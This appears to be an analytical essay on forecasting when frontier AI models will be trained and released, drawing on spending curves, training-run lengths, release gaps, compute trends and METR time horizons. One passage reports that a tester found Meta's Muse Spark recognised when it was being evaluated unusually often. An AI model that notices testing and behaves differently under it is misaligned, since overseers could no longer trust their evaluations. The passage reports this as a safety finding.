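Lee and colleagues' model has the opposite weakness, because in its equations purchased material adds to a programme's cost but never to its speed. In AI development, more chips can shorten a training run or let researchers try more ideas, so an AI version would need to let each worker's output rise with the available computing power. Outsiders don't have the data to estimate that relation. The effect would also be limited by the need for coordination. A developer that raises twice as much money can rent twice as many chips, if suppliers have them, but the people who design the run still have to agree on how to use them.

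Models also share hardware, so the total in a contract for computing power is not the K of any one model. Under its ten-year agreement with Amazon, for example, Anthropic will pay for computing power that many models use, and some of it may serve customers rather than train models.

The Navy's MH-60S helicopter is a similar case from defence. It was supposed to take four years and $71 million to develop, but Tate, Coonce and Guggisberg (2018), in *Quantifying Annual Affordability Risk of Major Defense Programs*, found that development spending went on for 19 years and passed $670 million. The Navy had ordered an unarmed cargo helicopter, and a series of upgrades turned it into an armed one that could also search for mines. Using the last year of spending to date the first helicopter would therefore have given an answer that was wrong by many years.

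A follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Year-by-Year Cost Variance of Major Defense Programs* (Tate and Guggisberg, 2019), replaced the single Weibull curve with a more flexible method that combines several basic shapes. This was partly because some programmes were really several developments in a row under one funding line, while others, such as ballistic missile defence, paid for continuous improvement with no definite end. The new method describes such budgets better, but it can't supply an end date for work that has none, such as an AI developer's continuous updating of its models.

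### Cuts, caps and the date of one model

The curves are most useful for AI when the question concerns a whole budget, most clearly when funding is cut. *Revising R & D Program Budgets When Considering Funding Curtailment* (Porter, 2001) uses them to redraw a programme's yearly budgets after one year's funding falls, assuming the programme's requirements stay the same. The end date can stay fixed or move.

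Lee and colleagues show that the rise in total cost varies with the square of the funding cut, so a small cut barely changes the total. If the pace of funding falls by a small fraction s, the affected work therefore takes about 1/(1 − s) times as long. A 10% cut, for example, delays a year's work by about six weeks.

If an AI developer plans to spend $12 billion on new models next year but raises only $9 billion, and the shortfall slows all its work equally, the year's work will take about 16 months, or closer to 17 with continuing overheads like those in Lee and colleagues' example. This is a reasonable estimate for the developer's work as a whole, but not for its next flagship model, because managers may protect that model and drop a smaller one.

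A capped budget also allows a rough answer, provided that someone has fixed the total. Under the Norden–Rayleigh curve,

duration ≈ 1.66 × total cost / highest annual spending

Among 17 completed defence programmes, Lee and colleagues found a ratio of about 1.77 instead of 1.66. Suppose that a government gives an AI project $20 billion, with no more than $4 billion in any year. The project would take 8.3 years with a ratio of 1.66 and 8.9 years with a ratio of 1.77. It would need at least five years to spend its full budget, and this is the safest of the three figures because it doesn't depend on any spending curve. The project could finish sooner if the work cost less than $20 billion.

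Extra funding speeds up development less reliably than cuts delay it. Colla treats capacity beyond what the work requires as slack, and Tate and colleagues remark that programmes with too much money tend to find something to spend it on. I would therefore trust a forecast that a cut will cause a delay more than a forecast that a new funding round will bring a release forward.

The curves can't predict the date of a single model. Even if a developer published its spending on that model, the early figures would be little help in predicting when the work would end. A $10 billion effort that peaks in year two spends about $1.18 billion in its first year, and a $40 billion effort that peaks in year four spends about $1.23 billion. That difference of about 5% is well within the normal variation in annual budgets. Yet the smaller effort finishes after 5.3 years and the larger after 10.6.

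A model's timing may also depend on factors other than money. Anthropic postponed its pretraining run for security and alignment reasons, which spending curves do not account for.

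## How long does it take to train, test and release a frontier model?

Spending curves can't date a single model, but the hardware gives a usable estimate of how long its pretraining will take. A forecaster divides the total arithmetic in the run by the amount the chips can do in a day:

days = training FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that the run achieves, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Chips fall short of their rated speed partly because they wait for data from one another.

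Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and expects 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ per day, so the run takes about 145 days. With 200,000 chips it takes about 72 days, if utilisation stays at 40%.

According to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment that compares large training runs, utilisation has varied by less than a factor of two over six years. Engineers have found ways to use chips more efficiently, but the extra communication in larger clusters has cancelled most of the gain. Variation of that size still affects a schedule, since the 145-day run would take 193 days at 30% utilisation and 116 days at 50%.

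Breakdowns add more time. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) cites the logbook of OPT, an earlier Meta language model. OPT's engineers could not keep a cluster of 128 machines training for more than a day or two without a failure that someone had to find and fix. If breakdowns take up a tenth of the calendar time, 145 days of training would take 161 days.

### Why developers avoid very long runs

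Chips and training methods keep improving while a run is under way, so a long run can finish after one that started later on better equipment. According to *AI scaling*, a list of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a developer's own capacity grew that fast, it could delay a 20-month run by seven months, use twice the capacity, and finish 17 months from now. Delaying a five-month run by seven months would mean finishing in nine and a half months instead of five. At this rate of growth, waiting helps only if the run would otherwise last more than about ten months.

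Sevilla and colleagues derive a general limit. They imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. If it starts L years before the deadline, it gets L years of computing, but on chips that it bought L years earlier. When the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate of g per year, the total is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Better chips alone, at g = 0.281, would allow runs of up to 3.6 years. Better algorithms add 0.541 to g and cut the limit to 1.2 years. Growing budgets add another 1.03, which cuts it to six and a half months. A developer that can add newly bought chips during a run has less reason to wait for a bigger budget, and in May 2026 the team added a calculation for this case, with a limit of 10.2 months.

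Epoch AI has also updated the growth rates, to threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware. It leaves budgets out of the calculation because it expects developers to add chips during a run. The limit is then 12 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35), or about 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

A developer doesn't lose much by training for well under the maximum time. In this model, a run of half the optimal length still gets 82% as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), and a three-month run gets about two-thirds. The shorter run starts later, when the developer knows more about which methods work. Sevilla and colleagues expect uncertainty about methods to make real runs shorter than their formula suggests.

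### How long real runs have lasted

In an undated analysis, Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models had lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. The analysis covered 38 models, each among the five largest by training compute at publication. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

The largest runs don't show this growth. A separate table from Epoch AI, whose latest entry dates from July 2025, gives both compute and duration for six models above 10²⁵ FLOP:

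| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

The largest of these runs used 32 times as much compute as the smallest, but every run lasted about three months. If run lengths had grown by a factor of 1.4 each year from GPT-4's 95 days, Grok 3 would have trained for about 180 days. Much of the measured growth probably comes from earlier years. GPT-3, published in 2020, trained for 15 days, and Google's PaLM, published in 2022, trained for 64.

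Developers seem to pick a length of about three months and let the number of chips determine the compute. The 100,000 chips in the example would perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, close to the figure for Grok 3. The match isn't an independent test of the formula, because analysts often estimate a secretive developer's compute from its chips and the length of its run. The sample is also only six runs, and developers may have kept longer ones secret. Still, three months is a better first guess for a new pretraining run than extrapolating the 1.4-fold trend, with some probability on any length up to nine months.

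### Work before and after the run

Before committing a whole cluster to one run, a developer tests its methods on small models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes how the company did this for the first model from its new AI division. The team trained a series of small models and fitted a scaling law, an equation that relates performance to training compute. It concluded that its new methods could match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute.

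A released model can serve the same purpose. Meta calls Muse Spark the first step on its "scaling ladder", and Fortune (2026) explains that the company has to validate its methods on each generation before it trains a larger one. A delay to a small model can therefore delay the larger one that follows.

Post-training follows pretraining, and its length is hard to calculate because it has no natural end. Meta reports that during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, the success rate on training tasks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds three percentage points, the next three points take another 2,000 steps, and the three after that take 4,000. The developer has to decide when another gain is no longer worth the wait. According to The Decoder, Amodei has also said that a model's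 intelligence and personality can change unpredictably from one version to the next, so a team may have to repeat work it thought it had finished.

Next, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the developer combines the model with other components, such as a user interface and content filters. Testers need time with the resulting system. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators at least 20 business days (about four weeks) for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that longer testing may delay releases.

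The delay from testing depends on when testing starts. Tests on an early version can run alongside post-training, but the model may change afterwards. Meta gave Apollo Research, an outside tester, a version of Muse Spark from shortly before launch. Apollo found that it recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Meta then investigated whether this affected the model's behaviour and concluded that it was not a reason to delay the release. A more worrying result from that investigation could have delayed the launch.

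Finally, the developer needs enough chips to run the model for its users. These chips, its serving capacity, may already be busy. In 2026 OpenAI decided to close its video app Sora to free computing power for a new model and other priorities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its internal parameters) for anyone to download, users have to find the chips themselves. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and offered access on its own servers the same day. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the weights followed 11 days later, on 27 July, and that Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked processors to run them, so 27 July was not really a release date for users without such a machine. The paper recommends recording four dates for each model: its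 announcement, its availability on the developer's servers, the publication of its weights, and the day a given user can run it.

### Meta's Avocado

Meta's model code-named Avocado is a rare case in which outsiders learned both planned and actual dates. According to a March 2026 report in The Indian Express, based on accounts from people with knowledge of the project, Meta finished pretraining Avocado at the end of 2025 and began post-training in January, when the team set a mid-March release target. That schedule left at most about ten weeks for post-training, testing and launch preparations.

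By March, Avocado had beaten Google's Gemini 2.5 on internal tests but not the newer Gemini 3.0, and it trailed rival models in reasoning, coding and writing. Meta postponed the release until at least May.

Meta announced Muse Spark on 8 April. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) identifies it as Avocado, built over the previous nine months. According to Deccan Herald, Avocado is Meta's name for a family of models that includes Muse Spark. Both descriptions could be true, but if Avocado is a family, the March report may have been about a different member of it. If it was the same model, Meta released it about three and a half weeks after the original target and at least three weeks before the revised one. The gap between the end of pretraining and release would then be about 14 weeks, roughly a third longer than planned.

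Meta had not solved all the problems that reportedly caused the delay. On launch day it acknowledged that Muse Spark still trailed other companies' models in coding. Post-training may have improved the model enough in other respects to justify releasing it, or Meta may have lowered its standard for release.

The April release was also only partial. The public could use Muse Spark in the Meta AI app and on its website, and it was due to reach WhatsApp and Instagram in the following weeks. Meta gave only selected users a private preview of the application programming interface (API), which lets outside programmers' software send requests to the model. In early June, Mint carried a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had delayed the wider API release several times and had no date for it. A spokesman replied that it would come that month.

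*Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) announced a public API preview for American developers on 8 July, exactly three months after the first launch. By then Meta had a newer version, as *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (Meta, 2026) explains. Meta later opened the preview to more countries. American developers without private access therefore waited about 27 weeks from the end of pretraining, almost twice as long as app users.

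These stages limit how much time a larger cluster can save. If the 145-day run in the earlier example were followed by 14 weeks of work before the model's first release, the total would be 243 days. Doubling the chips would halve the training run but shorten the total by only 30%, to 170 days, unless the extra chips also sped up the later work.

### From the end of training to release

GPT-4 took much longer to reach the public. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says the model finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release in March 2023. In a launch statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said it had spent six months aligning the model, using lessons from adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and from ChatGPT. The gap was more than twice as long as the 95-day training run. OpenAI kept improving the model during those months, so "finished training"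 cannot mean that the model was complete.

A more recent OpenAI model seems to have moved far faster. In late March 2026, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff in a memo that OpenAI had finished Spud's initial development. The Decoder describes this as the end of pretraining and says Altman expected a very strong model within "a few weeks". OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about a month after the memo, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

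The gap was probably longer than a month, though. Altman's memo shows only that pretraining had ended by late March, and it may have ended earlier. Axios also reports that some Nvidia employees had tested the model for several weeks before its release. A version good enough for office work must therefore have existed within a week or two of the memo, so OpenAI had probably started post-training before Altman wrote it.

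The gap between the end of training and release was about seven months for GPT-4, 14 weeks for Muse Spark and at least a month for GPT-5.5. These figures come from two companies and are based on different definitions of the end of training, so they are weak evidence that the gap is shrinking. One to four months is a reasonable working range for a 2026 model that its developer wants to sell as soon as it is ready. The gap can be longer if the developer deliberately holds the model back, as Anthropic did for four months with Mythos.

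### When is a model new?

Developers can post-train one base model repeatedly, so they can release models more often than they pretrain a new base model. The intervals between releases have become short. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of the tasks models can complete without written reasoning, lists Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April.

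Those releases are two or three months apart, which is too short for a three-month pretraining run followed by even one month of further work. Either some of the versions share a base model, or Anthropic was developing several base models at once. The release dates are consistent with both explanations.

The size of the step in a version number can also mislead. If GPT-5.5 is Spud, it came from a new pretraining run, even though its name suggests a small revision of GPT-5.4. In that case, OpenAI must have been training it well before GPT-5.4 came out, so the six weeks between the two releases, reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026), are almost no guide to how long GPT-5.5 took to develop.

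Suppose that a company releases a new base model every nine months and improved versions of it three and six months later. Its releases are three months apart. Someone who picks a day at random will wait an average of six weeks for the next release, but four and a half months for the next new base model. A forecaster who used the three-month interval to predict new base models would predict three times as many as the company releases.

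Meta's releases in 2026 show how much the definition can matter. Meta released Muse Spark in April, Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) calls Muse Spark 1.3 an update. The larger model that Meta had code-named Watermelon came out as Muse Wonder on 12 October, according to *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (Griffin, 2026). A forecast made in April that Meta would release its "next model" in July was right if an update counted, but three months too early if the question was about Watermelon, which the March report had already named as Avocado's successor.

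## Can growth in training compute be used to date future systems?

Training compute gives forecasters a target, such as a run passing 10²⁷ FLOP, that doesn't depend on how companies name or number their models. Training compute has also grown quickly for years, so forecasters can work out when it should reach a given level.

### From a growth rate to a date

If training compute grows by the same factor every year, the wait for a target is

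years = ln(target ÷ present) ÷ ln(annual factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November, the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which means that it doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold.

In September 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. That run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would be twenty times as large.

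| Growth per year | Wait for a twentyfold rise | Date, counting from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.9 years | May 2027 |
| 4× | 2.2 years | September 2027 |
| 3× | 2.7 years | Spring 2028 |

If training compute grows 4× instead of 5×, reaching any given target takes 16% longer. That adds less than four months in this example, but almost ten months for a target that would take five years to reach at 5×.

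An error in the starting compute estimate shifts the forecast date by the same amount however distant the target is. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) labels estimates "confident" if they are accurate to within a factor of three, which is equivalent to eight months of growth at 5× a year. "Likely" estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, or 17 months, and "speculative" ones by a factor of thirty, or just over two years.

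Published estimates of the same model's training compute can differ widely. Epoch AI lists 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (Nvidia chips rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, this implies 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or two to nine times the listed figure.

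The formula also assumes smooth growth, whereas the record for training compute moves in jumps. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023. At 5× a year from there, the record would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in March 2024. The first model known to have passed it was Grok 3, about eleven months later, with at least 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth from GPT-4 to Grok 3 was between 4.3× and 5× a year, depending on which estimate for Grok 3 is right, so the trend was sound despite the error in the threshold date.

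An earlier Epoch AI forecast was more accurate. It projected that training compute would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if it kept growing at 4× a year. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 after training for about 90 days, so its training run may have passed 10²⁶ FLOP before the end of 2024.

No known training run has set a new compute record since Grok 4. At 5× a year, the record should have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, and no known run comes close. Developers may have trained such models without disclosing enough to estimate their compute, as Costa's missing figures for 2026 suggest. Growth may also have slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes two temporary causes: companies were waiting for new data centres, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The average growth rate since 2020 can't show which explanation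 is right for the past year.

### Will there be enough chips?

Chip supply gives a partly independent check on these dates. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

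A developer's computing power can grow faster than the world total for a while if its share of that total rises. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, reaching the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If a company with a tenth of the world's AI computing power kept quadrupling each year while the total grew by 2.5× a year, its share would grow by a factor of 1.6 each year and reach half in about three and a half years. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the leading developers' growth will depend more directly on total chip production once their share is large. At the total's growth rate of 2.5× a year, a twentyfold rise takes 3.3 years, which would move the 10²⁸ FLOP run to October 2028.

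To finish in 90 days at 40% utilisation, that run would need about 3.2 million H100s. The largest data centre known in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. If it did nothing else from mid-November, it could complete the run in about 193 days, at the end of May 2027. That is roughly the earliest that training could end at a single site, although linking several sites or using lower-precision arithmetic could bring the date forward.

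For a 90-day run, the developer would have to wait for a larger site. If the record size keeps doubling every seven months, the rate that Epoch AI measured, a site with 3.2 million H100-equivalents would open around July 2027. Three months of training and one to four months of further work would put the release between November 2027 and February 2028, six to nine months later than the 5× trend implies. The release could easily be later still, because the site's owner will probably want some of it for other work.

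Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar spread. It combines projections of investment, chip performance and the length of training runs. The first model above 10²⁸ FLOP appears in 2027 in its aggressive scenario and in 2028 in its median one, while the conservative scenario has none before 2029. Investment accounts for most of the difference. By 2030 the largest cluster of chips costs $1 trillion in the aggressive scenario and $30 billion in the conservative one.

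### Counting the models above a threshold

A forecast can also cover many models at once, by estimating how many will have passed a threshold by a certain date. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. That is the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Their calculation has four steps:

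1. They project the world's stock of AI computing power, which grows by 4.1× a year. Three-quarters of the weight goes to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress.
2. They estimate the share of that computing power that goes to training, which falls from 40% to 30%.
3. They assign part of the training compute to the largest model.
4. They spread the rest over smaller models, following the way developers have divided it in the past.

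The second step matters less than it may seem. A fall from 40% to 30% cuts training compute by a quarter, which delays reaching any given total by about two and a half months at that rate of growth.

The third step adds much more uncertainty. In the historical data, the largest model's share of training compute ranges from 0.10 to 0.46. Suppose developers use 10²⁷ FLOP for training in one year. With a share of 0.10, the largest model uses 10²⁶ FLOP and the others use 9 × 10²⁶ in total. With a share of 0.46, it uses 4.6 × 10²⁶ and the others use 5.4 × 10²⁶. If the others average 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, there are 30 of them in the first case and 18 in the second. The higher share therefore means fewer models, but it brings the next record run forward by about 13 months if training compute grows 4.1× a year.

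Kumar and Manning estimate this share from only six data points, too few to tell whether it is rising, falling or just varying from year to year. Even if the six values were independent draws from a distribution that never changed, the next one would have a two in seven (29%) chance of falling outside their range. The final interval also has to allow for errors in the growth of the stock, the training share and the spread over smaller models, which helps explain why its upper bound is three times its lower bound.

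The forecast can be checked earlier, at the end of 2026, when Kumar and Manning expect 51 to 119 models, with a median of 77. Epoch AI's latest itemised list has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that it could not rule out. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the list is only a minimum count. According to Epoch AI, developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. If that pace continued from 33 models in June 2025, there would be 69 by the end of 2026, slightly below the median. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to pass the threshold. These figures are compatible with the forecast, but testing it will require a proper count.

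Even a proper count of models depends on whether post-trained versions are counted separately. Epoch AI counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base, count once. A regulator who counted each version separately would find more models without any extra pretraining runs.

Kumar and Manning forecast that 45 to 148 models will exceed the higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, so the two forecasts overlap. Epoch AI found that its near-term results depended heavily on how many models came close to the size of the largest one. Kumar and Manning's calculation has much the same weakness in its largest-model share, so the overlap is only weak confirmation.

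### Most of the compute goes to experiments

Most of a company's computing power doesn't go into finished models, which makes it harder to date the company's next model from its total computing power. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, unreleased models, and other research.

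The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. Not knowing whether a company is more like OpenAI or MiniMax adds about six months of uncertainty to a forecast date at 5× growth.

The OpenAI estimate has two weaknesses. As Epoch AI explains, the totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter of the year. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP, and experiments account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Still, these problems would have to be very large to change the conclusion that final runs took a minority of the compute.

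OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion in 2024 on inference (running models for users), so final training runs took about 7% of its total spending on computing power. Kumar and Manning's forecast starts with a training share of 40%. That share is for the whole world, and a forecaster who applied it to OpenAI would expect training runs almost six times too large.

The split between inference and research and development (R&D) also changes over time. According to Epoch AI, R&D took almost three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, but only roughly half of its compute in 2025. If spending is a fair guide to compute, a fourfold rise in total compute gave R&D only about 2.7 times as much.

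AI 2027 projects that experiments will remain a large use of compute, with the leading company eventually devoting 35% of its total to them and another 20% to generating training data.

### Does a newer model use more compute?

Using a compute trend to date a particular model also requires assuming that the model will be larger than the one before it. OpenAI's models followed this pattern for years, with each whole-number generation of GPT using roughly 100 times as much training compute as the last. If training compute grows 5× a year, a hundredfold rise takes 2.9 years, so a forecaster starting from GPT-4 would have expected GPT-5 in January 2026.

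OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that its final training run probably used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI has not published the compute used for either model, so this is a well-supported inference.

Improvements in post-training explain this. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get far more from post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough figure and varies between tests.

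OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model, but that would have required more experiments, training data and time, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could in the time available. If so, commercial pressure helped to set the date and the date limited the compute, so forecasting the date from compute reverses cause and effect.

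GPT-5 was not an isolated case. According to Epoch AI, most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of 5× a year would have multiplied the compute of the largest runs by 56 over the same period. The 5× trend describes only the largest models, which are often not the best-performing ones.

Epoch AI expected the gap to close because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, after which further gains would need bigger budgets. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which leads Epoch AI's capability index, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in September 2026, and the public evidence doesn't show whether the prediction was right.

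### Effective compute

One response to the GPT-5 problem is to use effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the FLOP, efficiency has risen tenfold. A model can then use less training compute than its predecessor and still have more effective compute, which may well be true of GPT-5.

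Dating future systems this way is difficult because nobody knows precisely how fast efficiency is growing. According to Epoch AI, existing estimates range from 1.8× to 5.3× a year. Combined with 5× annual growth in training compute, these imply that effective compute grows between 9× and 26.5× a year. A thousandfold rise would take 3.1 years at the lower rate and 2.1 years at the higher one, a difference of a year even if the growth in training compute is not in doubt.

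A smooth annual rate can also hide sudden changes. The new post-training methods saved perhaps as much pretraining compute in one step as four years of progress at 1.8× a year would. A trend fitted just before September 2024 would have missed this step, and one fitted just afterwards might have led forecasters to expect another too soon.

A forecast of effective compute can't serve as an independent check on a capability trend, because it already contains evidence about capability. Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same test score. Epoch AI even estimates the training compute of some secretive developers' models from their test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. The pace can also change for reasons other than compute. METR found that compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

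The calculations suggest that the first training run above 10²⁸ FLOP will happen between mid-2027 and late 2028, or possibly later if investment falls. The public may learn of it months afterwards, or never get a reliable estimate of it. Forecasts of total chip supply are more reliable because sales are easier to observe than training runs.

The same trends are a poor way to date a named model such as GPT-7, because OpenAI could give that name to a run of 10²⁷ FLOP or one of 10²⁸. If compute grows 5× a year, those two sizes are 17 months apart. Until there is evidence of the run's size, a forecaster would do better to look for signs that pretraining has begun and add up the time the remaining stages should take.

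## Can trends in measured capability be used to date future systems?

A forecaster can leave out compute and extrapolate the capabilities of the best models. METR's time horizon suits this because it is measured in hours of skilled human work, which stay meaningful as models improve, whereas an ordinary test score cannot exceed 100%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the team recorded how long their successful attempts took. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For each model, the team fitted a curve to the results:

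chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ maps any number to a probability and zero to 50%, so a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task exactly as long as its horizon.

Horizons at 80% success were a quarter to a sixth as long as those at 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon at 50% would therefore complete about 80% of two-hour tasks. Because the curve is symmetrical, it would also complete about 20% of 50-hour tasks. These percentages are averages, and a model's success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker of its measurements, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it completed about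 a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues then plotted the horizons against release dates. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over this period the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They extrapolated that trend and expected the horizon to reach 167 hours, about one month of full-time work, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

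They trust the slope more than any single measurement. If the tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's measured horizon will be too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time hardly changes. But if every horizon were ten times too long, the forecast date would be too early by 3.3 doublings, or nearly two years at 207 days per doubling.

### From 16 hours to a month of work

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised task set with more long tasks. On this version, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The latest entry on the tracker in mid-August was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had added on 8 May. METR warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

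The measurements therefore support a starting point of at most 16 hours. Reaching 167 hours from there takes log₂(167 / 16), or about 3.4, doublings.

| Doubling time | Wait | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 300 days | March 2027 |
| 4 months | About 410 days | June 2027 |
| 196 days | About 660 days | About March 2028 |

All three dates are earlier than the range Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025. Even the slowest projection starts well above their original trend, which makes its date earlier.

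The starting point is uncertain too. If the best model in May had a horizon of 32 hours rather than 16, each date would be between three and six and a half months earlier. An error of that size is quite possible. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than the number needed to get from 16 hours to a month of work.

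The interval is so wide because the test had few tasks the model couldn't do. Only 19 of its software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Understanding AI concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a doubling time fitted mainly to the newest models, though the models of 2024 and 2025 were well within the test's range.

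Adding harder tasks is the obvious solution, but it would take many hours of human work. The human attempts behind the 2025 paper took 2,529 hours in total, and fifteen attempts at 167-hour tasks would take about as long. METR could instead rely on experts' estimates, as it already does for some tasks, but the human times would then be less certain. It has also developed another measure, the "expenditure horizon", which concerns when AI agents become more expensive than people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the paper on this measure leaves out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, so the measure can't fill the gap for the latest models.

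### Will the doubling time change?

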